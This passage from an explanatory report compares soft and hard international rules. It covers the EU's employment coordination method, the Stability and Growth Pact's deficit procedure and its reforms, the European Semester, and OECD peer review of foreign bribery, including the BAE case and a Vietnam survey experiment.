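The leaders also set the kind of employment target they had refused in 1997. They wanted 70% of working-age people, and more than 60% of women, to have jobs by 2010. The Commission was forecasting growth of about 3% a year, so the target looked easier to reach. It also applied to the Union as a whole, so no single government would clearly be to blame for missing it.

At Lisbon the leaders said that peer review should serve "mutual learning". This is evidence of what they hoped the method would do in new areas, but weaker evidence of why governments had made employment policy non-binding, since they had already done so at Essen more than five years earlier.

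### The case for learning by comparison

Defenders of the method think it suited the problem better than binding rules would have. Their first reason is that European welfare states differ, a point for which Schäfer cites the legal scholars David and Louise Trubek. Some countries regulate work mainly by law and others mainly through agreements between unions and employers, so the same rule could have different effects. In *New Governance, EU Employment Policy, and the European Social Model*, Trubek and Mosher place the strategy within a wider move towards governance that is "more accepting of diversity".

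Governments were also unsure what would reduce unemployment. Fischer and Tholoniat note that by 1996 only the Netherlands, Ireland and Denmark were doing noticeably better than before. Other countries had good reason to study these three, but nobody could be sure which of their policies had helped or whether the same policies would work in Spain or Italy.

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed this into a general theory of experimentalist governance, which *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination* (Borrás and Radaelli 2010) summarises. In this theory, a central authority cannot write a good rule for a problem it does not know how to solve, but someone in a national ministry or a local job centre may find a solution by trial and error. Governments should therefore agree on broad goals, pursue them in different ways, compare the results and spread what works. Sabel and Zeitlin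 also hoped that officials would argue more openly about the public interest if they were not bargaining over enforceable rules.

On this view, penalties could do harm, because a government that expects punishment for a poor result may hide it, and then nobody learns from the failure. Some of the Luxembourg guidelines fit this theory well. The 20% training target, for example, was the average of the three best-performing countries. Governments were also expected to help people soon after they lost their jobs, because the earlier focus on the long-term unemployed seemed to have made long-term unemployment worse.

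The argument from diversity is the weaker of the two. Trubek and Mosher themselves point out that many recent binding EU directives are fairly open and flexible. Schäfer notes that the Union's separate economic guidelines also gave individual countries specific advice on labour markets, much of it similar to the OECD's.

Uncertainty is a better reason for a soft method, but the leaders did not behave much like experimenters. Lionel Jospin in France and Tony Blair in Britain had different labour market policies, and each wanted the rest of Europe to adopt his own. Sabel and Zeitlin could reply that comparing results should test such rival convictions, but a useful comparison needs measurable goals and good data. According to Goetschy, most of the first national plans had no precise targets, budgets or timetables, and lacked the statistical tools for judging results.

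### Four procedures compared

Much of the early literature treated the Open Method as a new form of governance. Schäfer tested this claim by comparing the employment strategy with the OECD's surveys, the IMF's consultations and the Union's Broad Economic Policy Guidelines, which governments created in the Maastricht Treaty to coordinate national economic policies.

| Procedure | Common goals | National action plan | Discussion of each country |
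|---|---|---|---|
| OECD economic surveys | General | No | Half a day to a day in committee |
| IMF consultations | General | No | About half a day at the Executive Board |
| EU economic guidelines | 28 general recommendations for 2003–2005, plus 3 to 11 per country | No | Spread over three committees |
| EU employment strategy | Detailed guidelines and more than a hundred indicators | Yes | Less than an hour per plan, plus other committee meetings |

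He concluded that the four were variations on multilateral surveillance. In all four, governments discuss a draft written by international staff, and the reviewed country is free to ignore the result. The Union had clearer goals than the other two organisations and checked more closely whether governments followed its advice. Its main innovation was the action plan, which put a government's promises in writing so that others could compare them with what it did.

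The Union attracted less attention than the OECD. An OECD survey of Germany was the second item on the main German television news in August 2004, and Schäfer knew of no similar coverage of the employment strategy. Newspapers hardly mentioned the Union's recommendations, which made it difficult to shame anyone with them.

Schäfer also doubted that the method would change much, given the weak records of the OECD and the IMF where no money was at stake. This inference is less secure than the comparison, because EU officials meet far more often than OECD delegates and the Union has money to offer. In 1998 the Commission proposed organising its Social Fund, which pays for training and job schemes, around the four headings of the employment strategy.

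Idema and Kelemen (2006), whose work Borrás and Radaelli review, went further and called the Open Method a failure by design. They argue that shaming works only if the Commission can detect when a government falls short, is free to criticise it, and has enough authority for the criticism to hurt. They thought the method met none of these conditions. They also called it a red herring because it distracted scholars from the growing formality of the rest of EU policymaking.

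Borrás and Radaelli think it is a mistake to judge the open method of coordination by the standards of EU law. This is a fair defence if governments mainly wanted to learn, since they can learn without being shamed. It is less convincing as a defence of peer pressure, which the Commission was also trying to exert.

### What the method changed

Unemployment fell at first, from over 10% in 1997 to 7.7% in 2001, while the employment rate rose from around 60% to over 64%. Fischer and Tholoniat, who worked for the Commission, point out that economic growth was weaker than in the late 1980s but employment responded more strongly. Long-term unemployment, one of the strategy's main concerns, fell sharply in Spain and declined in Belgium and Italy. Fischer and Tholoniat think this broad improvement supports the idea that peer pressure and learning were effective.

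But all EU members took part in the strategy, so there were no similar countries outside it to compare them with. Wage moderation, which had begun in the late 1980s, and the spread of temporary contracts also help explain the new jobs. Unemployment then rose back to 9.0% by the end of 2004, while the reviews continued. In its own evaluation after five years, the Commission stressed how hard it was to separate the strategy's effects from those of the economic cycle and of reforms that had started elsewhere.

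Researchers have mostly looked for influence on policy instead. Goetschy found that in eight of the fifteen countries, the first action plans largely repeated measures that governments had already adopted or were preparing. The eight included Sweden, Austria and Finland, which had pressed hardest for the treaty chapter. Plans in others, such as Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, had some new elements. Jacobsson and Schmid later found little direct effect on domestic policy in Denmark and Sweden, and compared the exercise there to a diplomatic mission.

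Borrás and Radaelli report Kröger's findings on how the method affected policies on poverty and social exclusion in France and Germany. Only a small minority of the people involved in national policy knew about the action plans, and the main reforms in the plans had begun before the method existed. Many of those involved also could not read about foreign policies because they did not know the languages. However, the method brought somewhat more attention to homelessness, excessive debt and ethnic minorities.

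Borrás and Radaelli also surveyed the academic literature, choosing 52 articles that other scholars had cited. Of these, 25 reported some spread of information or learning, 14 found mostly cheap talk and 8 found that national policies had converged. An article could count in more than one group. The evidence is fairly thin, since 29 of the 52 articles had no original data and only one used explicitly quantitative methods.

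The best-supported effects are on officials and ideas. Several studies found that members of the Union's committees learned from one another and came to share terms such as "activation", which means moving people from benefits into work. Governments also had to produce comparable statistics. In an earlier review of the literature, Radaelli found much less of the learning that experimentalists most wanted, in which a local discovery changes national or European policy. According to Hartlapp, governments often used the method's tools in ways that encouraged bargaining, which made learning harder.

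The method could also help one side in a domestic argument. Fischer and Tholoniat describe European policymakers who hoped to use it against sceptical finance ministers, employers or unions at home. Borrás and Radaelli cite other studies that link learning in the Baltic countries to the conditions for joining the Union, and learning in Spain and Poland to political and economic dependence on it. These examples suggest that the Union's advice, like the IMF's, had more influence when a government needed something from the institution giving it.

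### The Kok report and what remains

By 2004 the Union was far behind its Lisbon goals. A group led by Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, blamed an overloaded agenda, poor coordination and above all governments' failure to act. It wanted the Commission to publish league tables, praising good performers and criticising bad ones. Member states firmly rejected this naming and shaming.

The 2005 reform made the process less demanding for governments. It merged the employment and economic guidelines and replaced the annual planning cycle with a three-year one. National reform programmes replaced separate employment plans. The Commission dealt more with each government individually, which left less room for review by other members. This suggests that governments did not value the method mainly for what they learned from one another.

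The Union missed its 2010 employment target, when about 64% of working-age people had jobs. It now aims for 78% by 2030, but counting only people aged 20 to 64, which leaves out most of those still at school. On that measure, the rate was already close to 76% in 2024.

As of 2026, the treaty still provides for the strategy's employment guidelines, and the Employment Committee and the joint report remain part of the European Semester, the Union's yearly review of economic policy. The Open Method continues under its own name in cultural policy, where groups of national experts compare practices without common numerical targets.

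The Union has since chosen hard law on one important labour question, minimum wages. Its 2022 directive obliges members to draw up an action plan if collective agreements cover fewer than 80% of workers, though it does not set a common minimum wage or even require countries to have a statutory one. Denmark and Sweden voted against the directive, and Denmark challenged it in court. In November 2025 the Court of Justice struck out two provisions and upheld the rest.

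### Motives from Essen to Lisbon

Schäfer's deadlock explanation fits much of this history. Governments disagreed about how to create jobs and whether the Union should be involved at all. Jospin, Blair and Kohl could sign the same text because it set out a procedure.

However, a deadlock would normally leave a record of rival binding proposals, as it did at the IMF in 1975. The Commission pressed for firmer commitments, and the Maastricht Treaty's limits on deficits and inflation were an obvious model. Yet according to Fischer and Tholoniat, none of the European actors proposed adding unemployment to those criteria. The accounts of the negotiations also do not mention any government offering to be bound by an employment policy of its own choosing.

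The governments that wanted a stronger employment policy mostly preferred soft law too, but for reasons that had little to do with whether it would create more jobs. Schäfer finds that social democratic governments insisted on national control partly because they feared that the Union would get the credit for reducing unemployment, an issue that won them votes. They also did not want to endanger the single currency. Their preference therefore supports the problem-solving explanation less than such a preference usually would.

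The two motives are harder to separate in the Nordic countries. Unions and employers in Denmark and Sweden settle wages and many working conditions themselves, and the two governments may sincerely believe that European rules would damage a system that works. That belief also gives them a reason to protect their own discretion. Their opposition to the minimum wage directive suggests that they object to binding European rules on wages even when the rules leave much room for national practice.

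Events after 1997 also favour the discretion explanation. Social democrats led most governments, so the disagreement between left and right should have mattered less. The remaining conservative governments could still veto a treaty change, but a majority could adopt stricter guidelines. At Lisbon, the leaders set more ambitious targets and extended the soft method to new subjects, without seriously trying to bind themselves. The mostly centre-right governments at Maastricht, by contrast, had accepted strict rules on their own budgets, partly to bind their successors.

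## The European Union's deficit rules: sanctions agreed by the same governments

The leaders who agreed on the employment chapter at Amsterdam in June 1997 also approved the Stability and Growth Pact, which allowed fines on members of the future single currency that ran large budget deficits. Comparing the chapter with the pact helps explain why the same governments choose hard law for one problem and soft law for another.

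### From the Maastricht limits to the Pact

The Maastricht Treaty set limits of 3% of GDP for a government's annual deficit and 60% for its total debt, though debt could be higher if it was falling towards that level quickly enough. Countries had to meet these and other criteria to adopt the euro. The Union could not yet fine countries that missed them, but euro membership was a valuable reward, and Schäfer notes that several countries worked hard to qualify.

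Once a country had joined the monetary union, it no longer had to limit its deficit to qualify. The treaty allowed fines for members with excessive deficits, but its provisions were general. In November 1995 Theo Waigel, the German finance minister, proposed a "stability pact" to tighten them. In *The Stability and Growth Pact*, Heipertz and Verdun (2005) reconstruct the negotiations from questionnaires and 40 interviews. Germany wanted a separate treaty with automatic fines, short deadlines and a numerical definition of the recessions that would excuse a larger deficit. France wanted to keep monetary union on track while leaving ministers as much discretion as possible.

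The definition of a severe recession was the hardest point to settle. Governments agreed that a fall in GDP of at least 2% would qualify and that ministers could decide whether somewhat smaller falls did too. Germany wanted this discretion to begin at 1%, and France at 0.5%. Chancellor Kohl and President Chirac agreed on 0.75% at Dublin in December 1996. Heipertz and Verdun point out that the figure had no economic basis. It was exactly halfway between the two positions, so neither leader lost face.

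Germany got its deadlines and a numerical definition, but not a separate treaty or automatic fines. Finance ministers would still vote at each important stage. They promised to use the procedure strictly, but Germany had to settle for a non-binding resolution containing that promise. The Pact therefore relied on soft law for the commitment Germany most wanted to guarantee.

### How a deficit can lead to a fine

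The excessive deficit procedure, in its 1997 form, worked as follows:

1. The Commission reported on a country whose deficit was above 3% of GDP or likely to rise above it. A committee of officials from finance ministries and central banks gave its opinion within two weeks.
2. If the Commission thought the deficit was excessive, it asked the Council of finance ministers to confirm this.
3. If the ministers agreed, they recommended that the government correct the deficit by a deadline.
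4. If the government did too little, the ministers could give it formal notice to take particular measures.
5. If it still did not comply, they could demand a deposit, which paid no interest and could later become a fine.

The Union could impose the last two steps only on euro members. According to the European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure*, the Commission proposed an annual deposit of 0.2% of GDP plus a tenth of the deficit above 3% of GDP. A country with a deficit of 5% would have to deposit 0.4% of its GDP. Hansard records that the final regulation capped a single fine at 0.5% of GDP.

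Sanctions also needed a two-thirds majority of the weighted votes. A government could not vote on its own case, but it could vote on the cases of other governments with the same deficit problems.

### Why deficits and not unemployment

One explanation is that when countries share a currency, one country's deficit hurts the others. If a government borrows heavily and spends the money, it may raise inflation throughout the euro area, and the European Central Bank may raise interest rates for everyone. Before monetary union, the borrower's currency would probably have weakened, so its own citizens would have suffered more of the harm. Other members might also have to rescue a government that could not repay its debts, even though the treaty forbade bailouts. Unemployment can spread through trade too, but it mostly harms the country where it starts.

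The spillover explanation fits the decision to fine only euro members. Three-quarters of respondents to Heipertz and Verdun's questionnaire also thought the Maastricht Treaty was insufficient for running the monetary union successfully. However, Heipertz (2003) reviewed the literature on the deficit limit and found the economic debate contradictory and inconclusive. Spillovers gave governments a reason to want some control over each other's budgets, but they do not explain why France, which wanted looser rules, conceded so much.

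A second explanation is that deficits are easier to measure and control than unemployment, which makes a binding rule easier to write but doesn't explain why governments would want one. Governments do have more direct control over their budgets, but statisticians measure unemployment too, and a recession can raise deficits as well as unemployment. The Pact excused deficits in severe recessions, and negotiators could have written a similar exemption into an unemployment target. Governments could also largely control training for the unemployed, so negotiators could have attached penalties to the training targets they accepted later that year.

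Agreement among experts probably mattered more. Schäfer describes a small circle of finance ministers and central bankers who had designed the monetary union and come to believe that it needed binding limits on deficits. No similar group agreed on how to reduce unemployment. This partly supports the deadlock explanation, because governments found hard law easier where they broadly agreed on substance. They still disagreed about how strict the rules should be and how much power ministers should keep.

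Germany's bargaining position helps explain how the governments settled that disagreement. The other governments had mostly been following the interest rates set by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and could hope to gain influence through a common central bank. Germany was giving up control of its monetary policy, and its threat to keep the mark was fairly credible. About 65% of Germans opposed the single currency in early 1995. Germany's constitutional court had approved the Maastricht Treaty only on condition that monetary union did not endanger economic stability, and the Bundesbank was pressing for stricter rules.

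Lionel Jospin's new French government tested Germany's position in June 1997 by hinting that it might veto the Pact. Germany replied that reopening the deal would seriously disrupt monetary union. France wanted the euro too much to take that risk, so it backed down and asked for the employment chapter and regular meetings of the euro countries' finance ministers. Heipertz and Verdun call the employment chapter a largely cosmetic concession.

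### How far leverage explains the difference

Schäfer's cases all ended in soft law, which creates a selection problem. The Pact helps address it because governments disagreed and still adopted binding rules. Germany could leave the others worse off if they refused. France also wanted a binding rule at the IMF in 1975, but it had little to withhold from the United States.

Disagreement can produce soft law even when the governments that want more have leverage. The supporters of a European employment policy had less leverage than Germany, but most of them did not want fines for unemployment. More leverage would probably have brought them a bigger programme or more ambitious guidelines. Leverage leads to hard law only if the government that has it also wants to be bound, or at least to bind others.

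Even Germany could not get its partners to give up their votes on sanctions, though they accepted numerical limits and deadlines. It lost most of its leverage when the euro was launched in 1999, since it could no longer refuse to join and keep the mark. From then on, the Pact depended on finance ministers' willingness to punish one another.

### Ireland's reprimand in 2001

Ireland was the first country that ministers formally criticised over its budget, although it had a surplus. Its plans for 2001 complied with the Pact, but its economy was overheating and had the highest inflation in the euro area. On 12 February 2001 the Council found that Ireland's tax cuts and spending increases were inconsistent with the Union's non-binding Broad Economic Policy Guidelines, and asked the government to take countervailing measures that year. The European Sources Online report *Council adopts a formal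 Recommendation critical of aspects of Ireland's budgetary policy* (2001) gives the Commission's estimate that Ireland needed restrictive measures worth at least 0.5% of GDP to offset the expansion.

The Union could not impose formal sanctions under the guidelines, and Charlie McCreevy, the Irish finance minister, rejected the criticism. The reprimand was unpopular in Ireland, where some commentators suggested that it might turn voters against the Treaty of Nice. By November an unexpected slowdown had reduced inflationary pressure. The Council then agreed that the inconsistency had "lost part of its force for this year", as McCreevy's department told the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2001).

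Germany was treated more gently under the harder procedure. Before Germany's 2002 election, the Commission wanted ministers to send Germany and Portugal early warnings about their growing deficits. Gerhard Schröder, Kohl's successor as chancellor, feared that a warning would hurt him with voters, and the Council issued neither warning.

Ireland was a small country with few votes, which may partly explain this contrast. But the soft procedure may also have been easier to use because ministers could criticise Ireland without starting a process that might end in a fine or setting a precedent that would cost their own governments money.

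### France and Germany in November 2003

France and Germany had deficits above 3% of GDP in 2002. The Council confirmed that the deficits were excessive and gave each country a deadline. The Commission later concluded that neither had done enough and recommended that the Council give them formal notice, the last stage before sanctions.

Both governments had promised tax cuts. Schröder was also pushing through unpopular reforms of pensions, health care and the labour market, and did not want to make further budget cuts on instructions from Brussels. Sanctions might have become a real possibility in 2006, when Germany expected its next election.

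On 25 November 2003 the Commission's recommendations failed to win the required majority. France and Germany had organised a blocking coalition, and Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain were too few to defeat it. The ministers then adopted their own conclusions, which suspended the procedures and accepted new promises from the two governments. According to Heipertz and Verdun, nobody in 1997 had expected the governments that wrote the rules to be the first to breach them.

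The Commission took the Council to court. In July 2004, the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' conclusions (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). It ruled that the Council could not invent a new way of suspending a procedure and could not rewrite its recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission. But the court refused to annul the failed vote, because a vote without a majority was not a legal decision. A procedure could therefore stop in practice if too few ministers voted to continue it.

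The court required ministers to follow the procedural rules, but it did not require them to impose sanctions. Daniel Gros, an economist in Brussels, told VOA that the Council still had "the last word" on fines. In *Soft law and sanctions*, Hodson and Maher (2004) similarly describe the Council's discretion as considerable but not unlimited. Both procedures ended in 2007 without a fine.

### Three reforms and an escape clause

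Governments have since rewritten the Pact three times, sometimes making it stricter and sometimes looser.

| Reform | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Annual targets for improving the underlying budget | More circumstances could excuse a deficit, and deadlines could be longer |
| 2011 | A numerical rule for reducing debt; most sanctions stand unless a qualified majority rejects them | – |
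| 2024 | Ceilings on spending growth and minimum debt reductions | Smaller fines and individual plans lasting four to seven years |

Many critics thought the 2005 reform had turned hard law into soft law, but Schelkle (2007), in *EU fiscal governance*, found early signs that the revised Pact constrained countries with excessive deficits more effectively. De Haan, Berger and Jansen wanted stricter rules and argued that large countries were less likely to comply. Afflatet (2017), in *Deficit Policy within the Framework of the Stability and Growth Pact*, found no sign that countries changed their deficit policies after joining the euro or after the breach of 2003. The Pact may never have had much influence, or it may have stopped governments from loosening fiscal policy once they had joined, though the events of 2003 make the second explanation less likely.

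The 2011 reform, which followed the euro area's debt crisis, was meant to prevent another blocking coalition. According to EU Monitor, "reverse qualified majority" voting means that ministers need a majority to block most sanctions, whereas before they needed one to impose them. This moved much of the discretion from the ministers to the Commission. In 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action against their deficits. The Commission recommended cancelling the fines, and the ministers agreed. By June 2026 no government had paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

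The 2011 debt rule was also very demanding. It required a country to cut the part of its debt above 60% of GDP by a twentieth each year, so a government with a debt of 120% had to aim for a cut of three percentage points. Since 2024, a comparable safeguard has required countries with debts above 90% to cut them by an average of one point a year, according to World Commerce Review's *How the new EU fiscal rules can succeed*. The safeguard does not apply while a country is correcting an excessive deficit.

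The 2024 reform cut the fine to at most 0.05% of GDP, charged every six months until the government takes effective action. The Commission describes the new sanctions as smaller and more gradual. A smaller fine may be more credible because ministers are less afraid to impose it, but they have not yet tried to impose one.

Governments can also obtain permission to spend more. In 2025 the Union began using a national escape clause to let members raise defence spending by up to 1.5% of GDP until 2028 without breaking their spending ceilings. By June 2026 the Council had activated it for 17 of the 27 members, including Germany. The Commission then proposed letting governments use part of the same allowance, up to 0.3% of GDP a year, to reduce their dependence on imported fossil fuels (*Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Spring Package*, 2026).

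The escape clause differs from what ministers did in 2003 because the rules provide for it and set a limit. Few people writing budget rules in 1997 would have planned for a large European rearmament. Like the withdrawal clauses in many treaties, the escape clause shows that binding rules can adapt to surprises, though a government has to ask permission to use it.

### How the European Semester combines the two

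Since 2011 the European Semester has brought most of the Union's economic reviews together. The Commission assesses each country and drafts its country-specific recommendations in the spring, and the Council normally adopts them in the summer. Each government receives a single set of recommendations, but the possible consequences of ignoring them vary.

| Subject of the advice | Possible consequence of ignoring it |
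|---|---|
| Growth of public spending | An excessive deficit procedure, with fines for euro members |
| Serious economic imbalances, such as dangerous private debt | A separate procedure, also with possible fines for euro members |
| Employment, education and most other reforms | Public criticism |
| Reforms promised in a national recovery plan | Loss of some recovery-fund money |

The categories overlap. In 2025, for example, the Council told governments to increase defence spending and to keep total spending growth below a ceiling (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *European Semester 2025*, 2025). A pension reform may be both ordinary advice and a condition for funding. The spending ceilings are Council recommendations, but exceeding them can help trigger the deficit procedure.

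The recovery fund, officially the Recovery and Resilience Facility, gave governments grants and loans after the pandemic, in instalments they received only after completing agreed reforms and investments. The fund resembles the credits of the European Payments Union more than it resembles ordinary peer review.

### How much of the advice governments follow

The latest scores appear in the European Commission's *2026 European Semester* (2026), published in June, about eleven months after the Council adopted the recommendations.

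| Progress on the 2025 recommendations | Share |
|---|---|
| Full implementation | 3% |
| Substantial progress | about 7% |
| Some progress | 40% |
| Limited progress | 42% |
| No progress | 8% |

The Commission called this "good progress" because governments had made at least some progress on half of the recommendations, about as many as a year earlier. It scores progress on the measures governments have taken so far, not on what their plans would achieve if carried out in full. A measure that a government has credibly announced but not yet adopted earns "limited progress". Governments had substantially or fully implemented only about a tenth of the recommendations, though many reforms take longer than a year. The Commission had also written the first drafts of the recommendations it was scoring.

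The 50% is close to the 52% that Edwards found for the OECD's advice, a figure that also counted partial reforms. The two figures use different scales and periods, so they cannot show which organisation has more influence. But the Union's additional powers have not produced an obviously higher rate.

The published scores do not separate advice backed by fines or money from other advice, and the subjects with the most progress do not make clear whether such backing matters. Governments made the most progress on private debt and insolvency, and on budget rules and institutions. Advice on budget rules and institutions is closely related to the deficit rules, but advice to reform insolvency law usually has no fines or money behind it. Progress was weakest on subjects such as financial services, the quality of law-making and state-owned companies.

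Of the seventeen countries outside the deficit procedure in 2025, eight kept their spending growth within their ceilings or within the extra room for defence. Ireland, Cyprus and Portugal exceeded their ceilings, but the Commission treated them as compliant because they had budget surpluses. The remaining six did not comply, though the threat of sanctions was fairly remote for some of them. Luxembourg and the Netherlands, for instance, had deficits and debts below the 3% and 60% limits.

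Countries already in the procedure were closer to sanctions, and some were reducing their deficits. Malta's fell below 3% of GDP ahead of its deadline, and Italy's fell from 3.4% in 2024 to 3.1% in 2025. The Commission recommended closing Malta's procedure even though Malta had exceeded its spending ceiling. It took no further steps against the other nine countries, but warned that Hungary was at risk of materially exceeding its ceiling in 2026. The countries that cut their deficits may have done so because of the procedure, or because investors and voters were worried about government debt.

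The recovery fund probably had more influence on the reforms it covered, since governments had to complete them to be paid. The Commission credits it with supporting long-delayed changes, including court reforms in Italy and Spain. But governments proposed their own plans and were likely to include reforms they already wanted. The Commission also counts recovery-fund reforms when it scores how far governments have followed its annual recommendations, so the money may have raised the overall implementation rate without making governments more responsive to ordinary advice.

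The end of the fund will be a better test. Governments had until 31 August 2026 to complete their promised reforms, and the last payments are due by the end of the year. If the scores fall in 2027 and 2028, especially in the countries that received the most money relative to their economies, that would suggest the payments mattered. The Commission wants to link the Semester to money again in the Union's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, by requiring national spending plans to address the problems it identifies.

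## Foreign bribery and money laundering: peer review with consequences

European finance ministers could legally fine one another's governments for excessive deficits but never did. In foreign bribery and money laundering, too, whether rules are legally binding is a poor guide to their consequences. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention is a binding treaty, but its parties monitor compliance only through peer review. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, issues recommendations that are not legally binding, yet countries that fail its reviews may find it harder to move money across their borders.

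### From the 1994 recommendation to a treaty

In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act after the Watergate investigations showed that many large American companies paid such bribes. No other country had a similar law, and American exporters complained that it cost them business. A French company bidding to build a power station, for example, could offer the minister a share of the price, while an American competitor could not. Several governments, including Germany's, even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

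Exporters as a group would be better off if none of them paid bribes, since bribes are expensive and only one bidder can win each contract. But if one government punishes its exporters for bribery and others do not, its exporters will lose contracts to foreign competitors. Each government therefore had a reason to wait for the others to act first.

In 1988 Congress told the president to negotiate with the other OECD members on foreign bribery, and the OECD set up a working group the next year. A US Senate report on the treaty notes that the OECD adopted its first recommendation in 1994 at American urging. The recommendation called for members to take effective steps against foreign bribery, but it was not binding and did not require criminal penalties. A second recommendation, in 1996, called on them to stop allowing tax deductions for bribes.

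By 1997 most members accepted that foreign bribery should be a crime, but they disagreed about what form the agreement should take. The United States wanted another recommendation, under which every country would quickly change its criminal law. France and Germany insisted on a treaty, arguing that they could not restrict their exporters unless their competitors were legally bound too. American officials suspected them of stalling. In May ministers agreed to negotiate a treaty by the end of the year and to submit bills to their parliaments by April 1998.

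The negotiators finished in November, at "the eleventh hour" according to the Los Angeles Times report *29 Countries Commit to Pact Against Bribery*, and 33 governments signed the convention in December. The competitive problem then returned at ratification. The anti-corruption group Transparency International warned in *Background Information for Editors* that no country was ready to be the first to have its exporters bound. The negotiators had planned for this by requiring that five of the ten largest exporters, together accounting for at least 60% of the ten's combined exports, ratify the convention before it could come into force. It came into force in February 1999.

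The convention requires governments to make foreign bribery a crime but lets them define it in their own words, as long as the law meets a common standard. Lawyers call this approach functional equivalence. *The OECD Convention on Bribery*, a note from the American Society of International Law, cites critics who complained that the convention did not oblige states to follow American law in imposing criminal penalties on companies.

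### How the bribery reviews work

Officials from all the parties sit on the OECD's Working Group on Bribery. Its reviews follow the same general steps as the economic surveys, but the questions have become harder with each round.

| Phase | Began | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1999 | Do the country's laws meet the convention's standard? |
| 2 | 2001 | Can its police, prosecutors and courts apply them? |
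| 3 | 2010 | Does it investigate and punish companies that bribe abroad? |
| 4 | 2016 | Has it fixed the weaknesses found earlier, and what has it enforced since? |

The reviewed government has much less control over the result than in an economic survey. The working group adopts its reports by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block criticism that all the others support. Other decisions, such as admitting a new country, require full consensus, according to OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*. Examiners from two other countries also visit the reviewed country and question prosecutors, companies, lawyers and campaigners, which makes it harder for officials to present only a favourable account.

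Examiners can be blunt in their reports. In Phase 3, they criticised Australia because 28 referrals to the federal police had led to only one case with prosecutions (Jensen and Malesky 2017, *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*).

If a government ignores its report, the working group can increase the pressure. OECD training slides list steps that include more frequent progress reports, a letter to ministers, a visit by a high-level delegation and a public statement. The group can also warn investors to take extra care when dealing with the country's companies, but it cannot fine anyone. Drago Kos, a former chair of the group, said that members are sovereign states and "we cannot literally force them to do anything".

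### Britain and the BAE case

The group's hardest test came from Britain, one of its larger members. BAE Systems, the country's biggest arms manufacturer, had sold aircraft to Saudi Arabia since the 1980s under the Al-Yamamah deal. In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office began investigating whether the company had bribed Saudi officials. The Saudi government threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism, and in December 2006 the office's director halted the investigation.

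Under Article 5 of the convention, national economic interest and the potential effect on relations with another state must not influence investigations. The British government replied that it had acted to protect national security, which Article 5 does not mention. This was a weak defence, because the danger to security arose from what another state might do if relations worsened. But rejecting this defence would have required the government to continue a prosecution that it believed might lead to deaths.

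Two campaign groups challenged the decision and won in the High Court in April 2008, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the ruling in July. The judges did not settle whether the decision complied with Article 5. The convention has no court, so only the working group could still pursue the question.

The group had expressed serious concern within weeks of the decision, and in March 2007 it ordered a supplementary review. In its October 2008 report, the group called Britain's efforts unsatisfactory and demanded a new bribery law, particularly because the old one made it very difficult to convict a company. It also warned that trading partners and development banks might start making extra checks on British firms.

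Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. Under the Act, a company commits a crime if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The working group probably helped get the Act passed, since it had criticised the old law for years and British ministers cited their international obligations. But the government's legal advisers had recommended reform in 1998, and an earlier bill had failed in 2003, so the group's criticism seems to have revived a stalled reform.

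The working group's review helped to change British law but had less effect on the case itself. The Serious Fraud Office never reopened the Saudi investigation, and in Britain BAE admitted only an accounting offence over a sale to Tanzania. American prosecutors imposed most of the punishment. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to making false statements about its compliance programme and paid a $400 million fine.

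### Foreign firms in Vietnam

Better laws do not necessarily reduce bribery. Asking companies directly is a poor way to find out whether they do, because a company that fears prosecution at home has good reason to lie. Jensen and Malesky tried to avoid this problem by using a "list experiment" in seven annual surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam.

The surveys asked how companies had sped up their registration when they entered the country. A random half of the respondents saw three harmless methods, such as following the procedures on a website or hiring a local law firm. The other half saw the same three methods plus paying an informal charge. Companies reported only how many methods they had used, so nobody could tell whether a particular company had paid a bribe. The first group averaged 1.629 methods and the second 1.882. The difference, 0.253, implies that about 25% of companies had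 paid.

When the survey asked about bribes directly, the share of firms from convention countries that refused to answer rose from 26% to 33% once Phase 3 began. A researcher who relied on the direct question could have mistaken these refusals for evidence that firms were not paying bribes.

Jensen and Malesky compared companies that registered before 2010, when Phase 3 began, with those that registered later.

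| Home country of the firm | Paid a bribe, registered before 2010 | Paid a bribe, registered from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Party to the convention | 30% | 22% |
| Not a party | 21% | 27% |

After allowing for differences between industries and firms, Jensen and Malesky estimated that bribery among firms from convention countries fell by 19.3 percentage points relative to other firms. Their estimates imply that bribery fell by only about five points among convention firms, and that the rest of the difference came from a rise among other firms, chiefly Taiwanese and Chinese ones. The relative figure still measures the convention's effect if bribery would otherwise have risen equally in both groups. Jensen and Malesky think it would have, because Vietnam had recently joined the World Trade Organization and there was more money to be made there.

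Jensen and Malesky also grouped countries by how much they enforced their laws. Where home governments had investigated or punished at least some companies, bribery fell by 22.5 points relative to non-members, or about eight points in absolute terms. Where governments had done nothing, bribery stayed roughly level. Jensen and Malesky attribute this to companies' fear of appearing in a critical report, but the estimate for these countries is too imprecise to confirm it. Peer review seems to work best when it leads prosecutors to act. New investigations in convention countries rose from 80 in the four years before Phase 3 to 150 in the four years after, but more than half of the parties still did little or nothing.

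British firms fit this pattern, since their estimated bribery rate fell from 45% to 24%. But the study had few British firms, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

Another weakness is that the experiment counted hiring a consultant among the harmless methods, although companies can use consultants to pay bribes. If stricter reviews led firms to hide bribes by paying them through intermediaries, the experiment would record less bribery than there was. For kickbacks on government contracts, which matter more for competition between exporters, the study could not compare the periods before and after 2010, and its results were less robust.

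The convention did not necessarily reduce the total amount of bribery. When some companies stop bribing, those outside the rules may find bribes more worthwhile. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) call the resulting rise in bribery among outsiders "regulatory leakage". Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?* reports that this rise was large enough to offset the fall among convention firms. The competitive problem therefore recurs between members and non-members, which gives members a good reason to recruit more exporting countries, especially China.

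### The American pause of 2025

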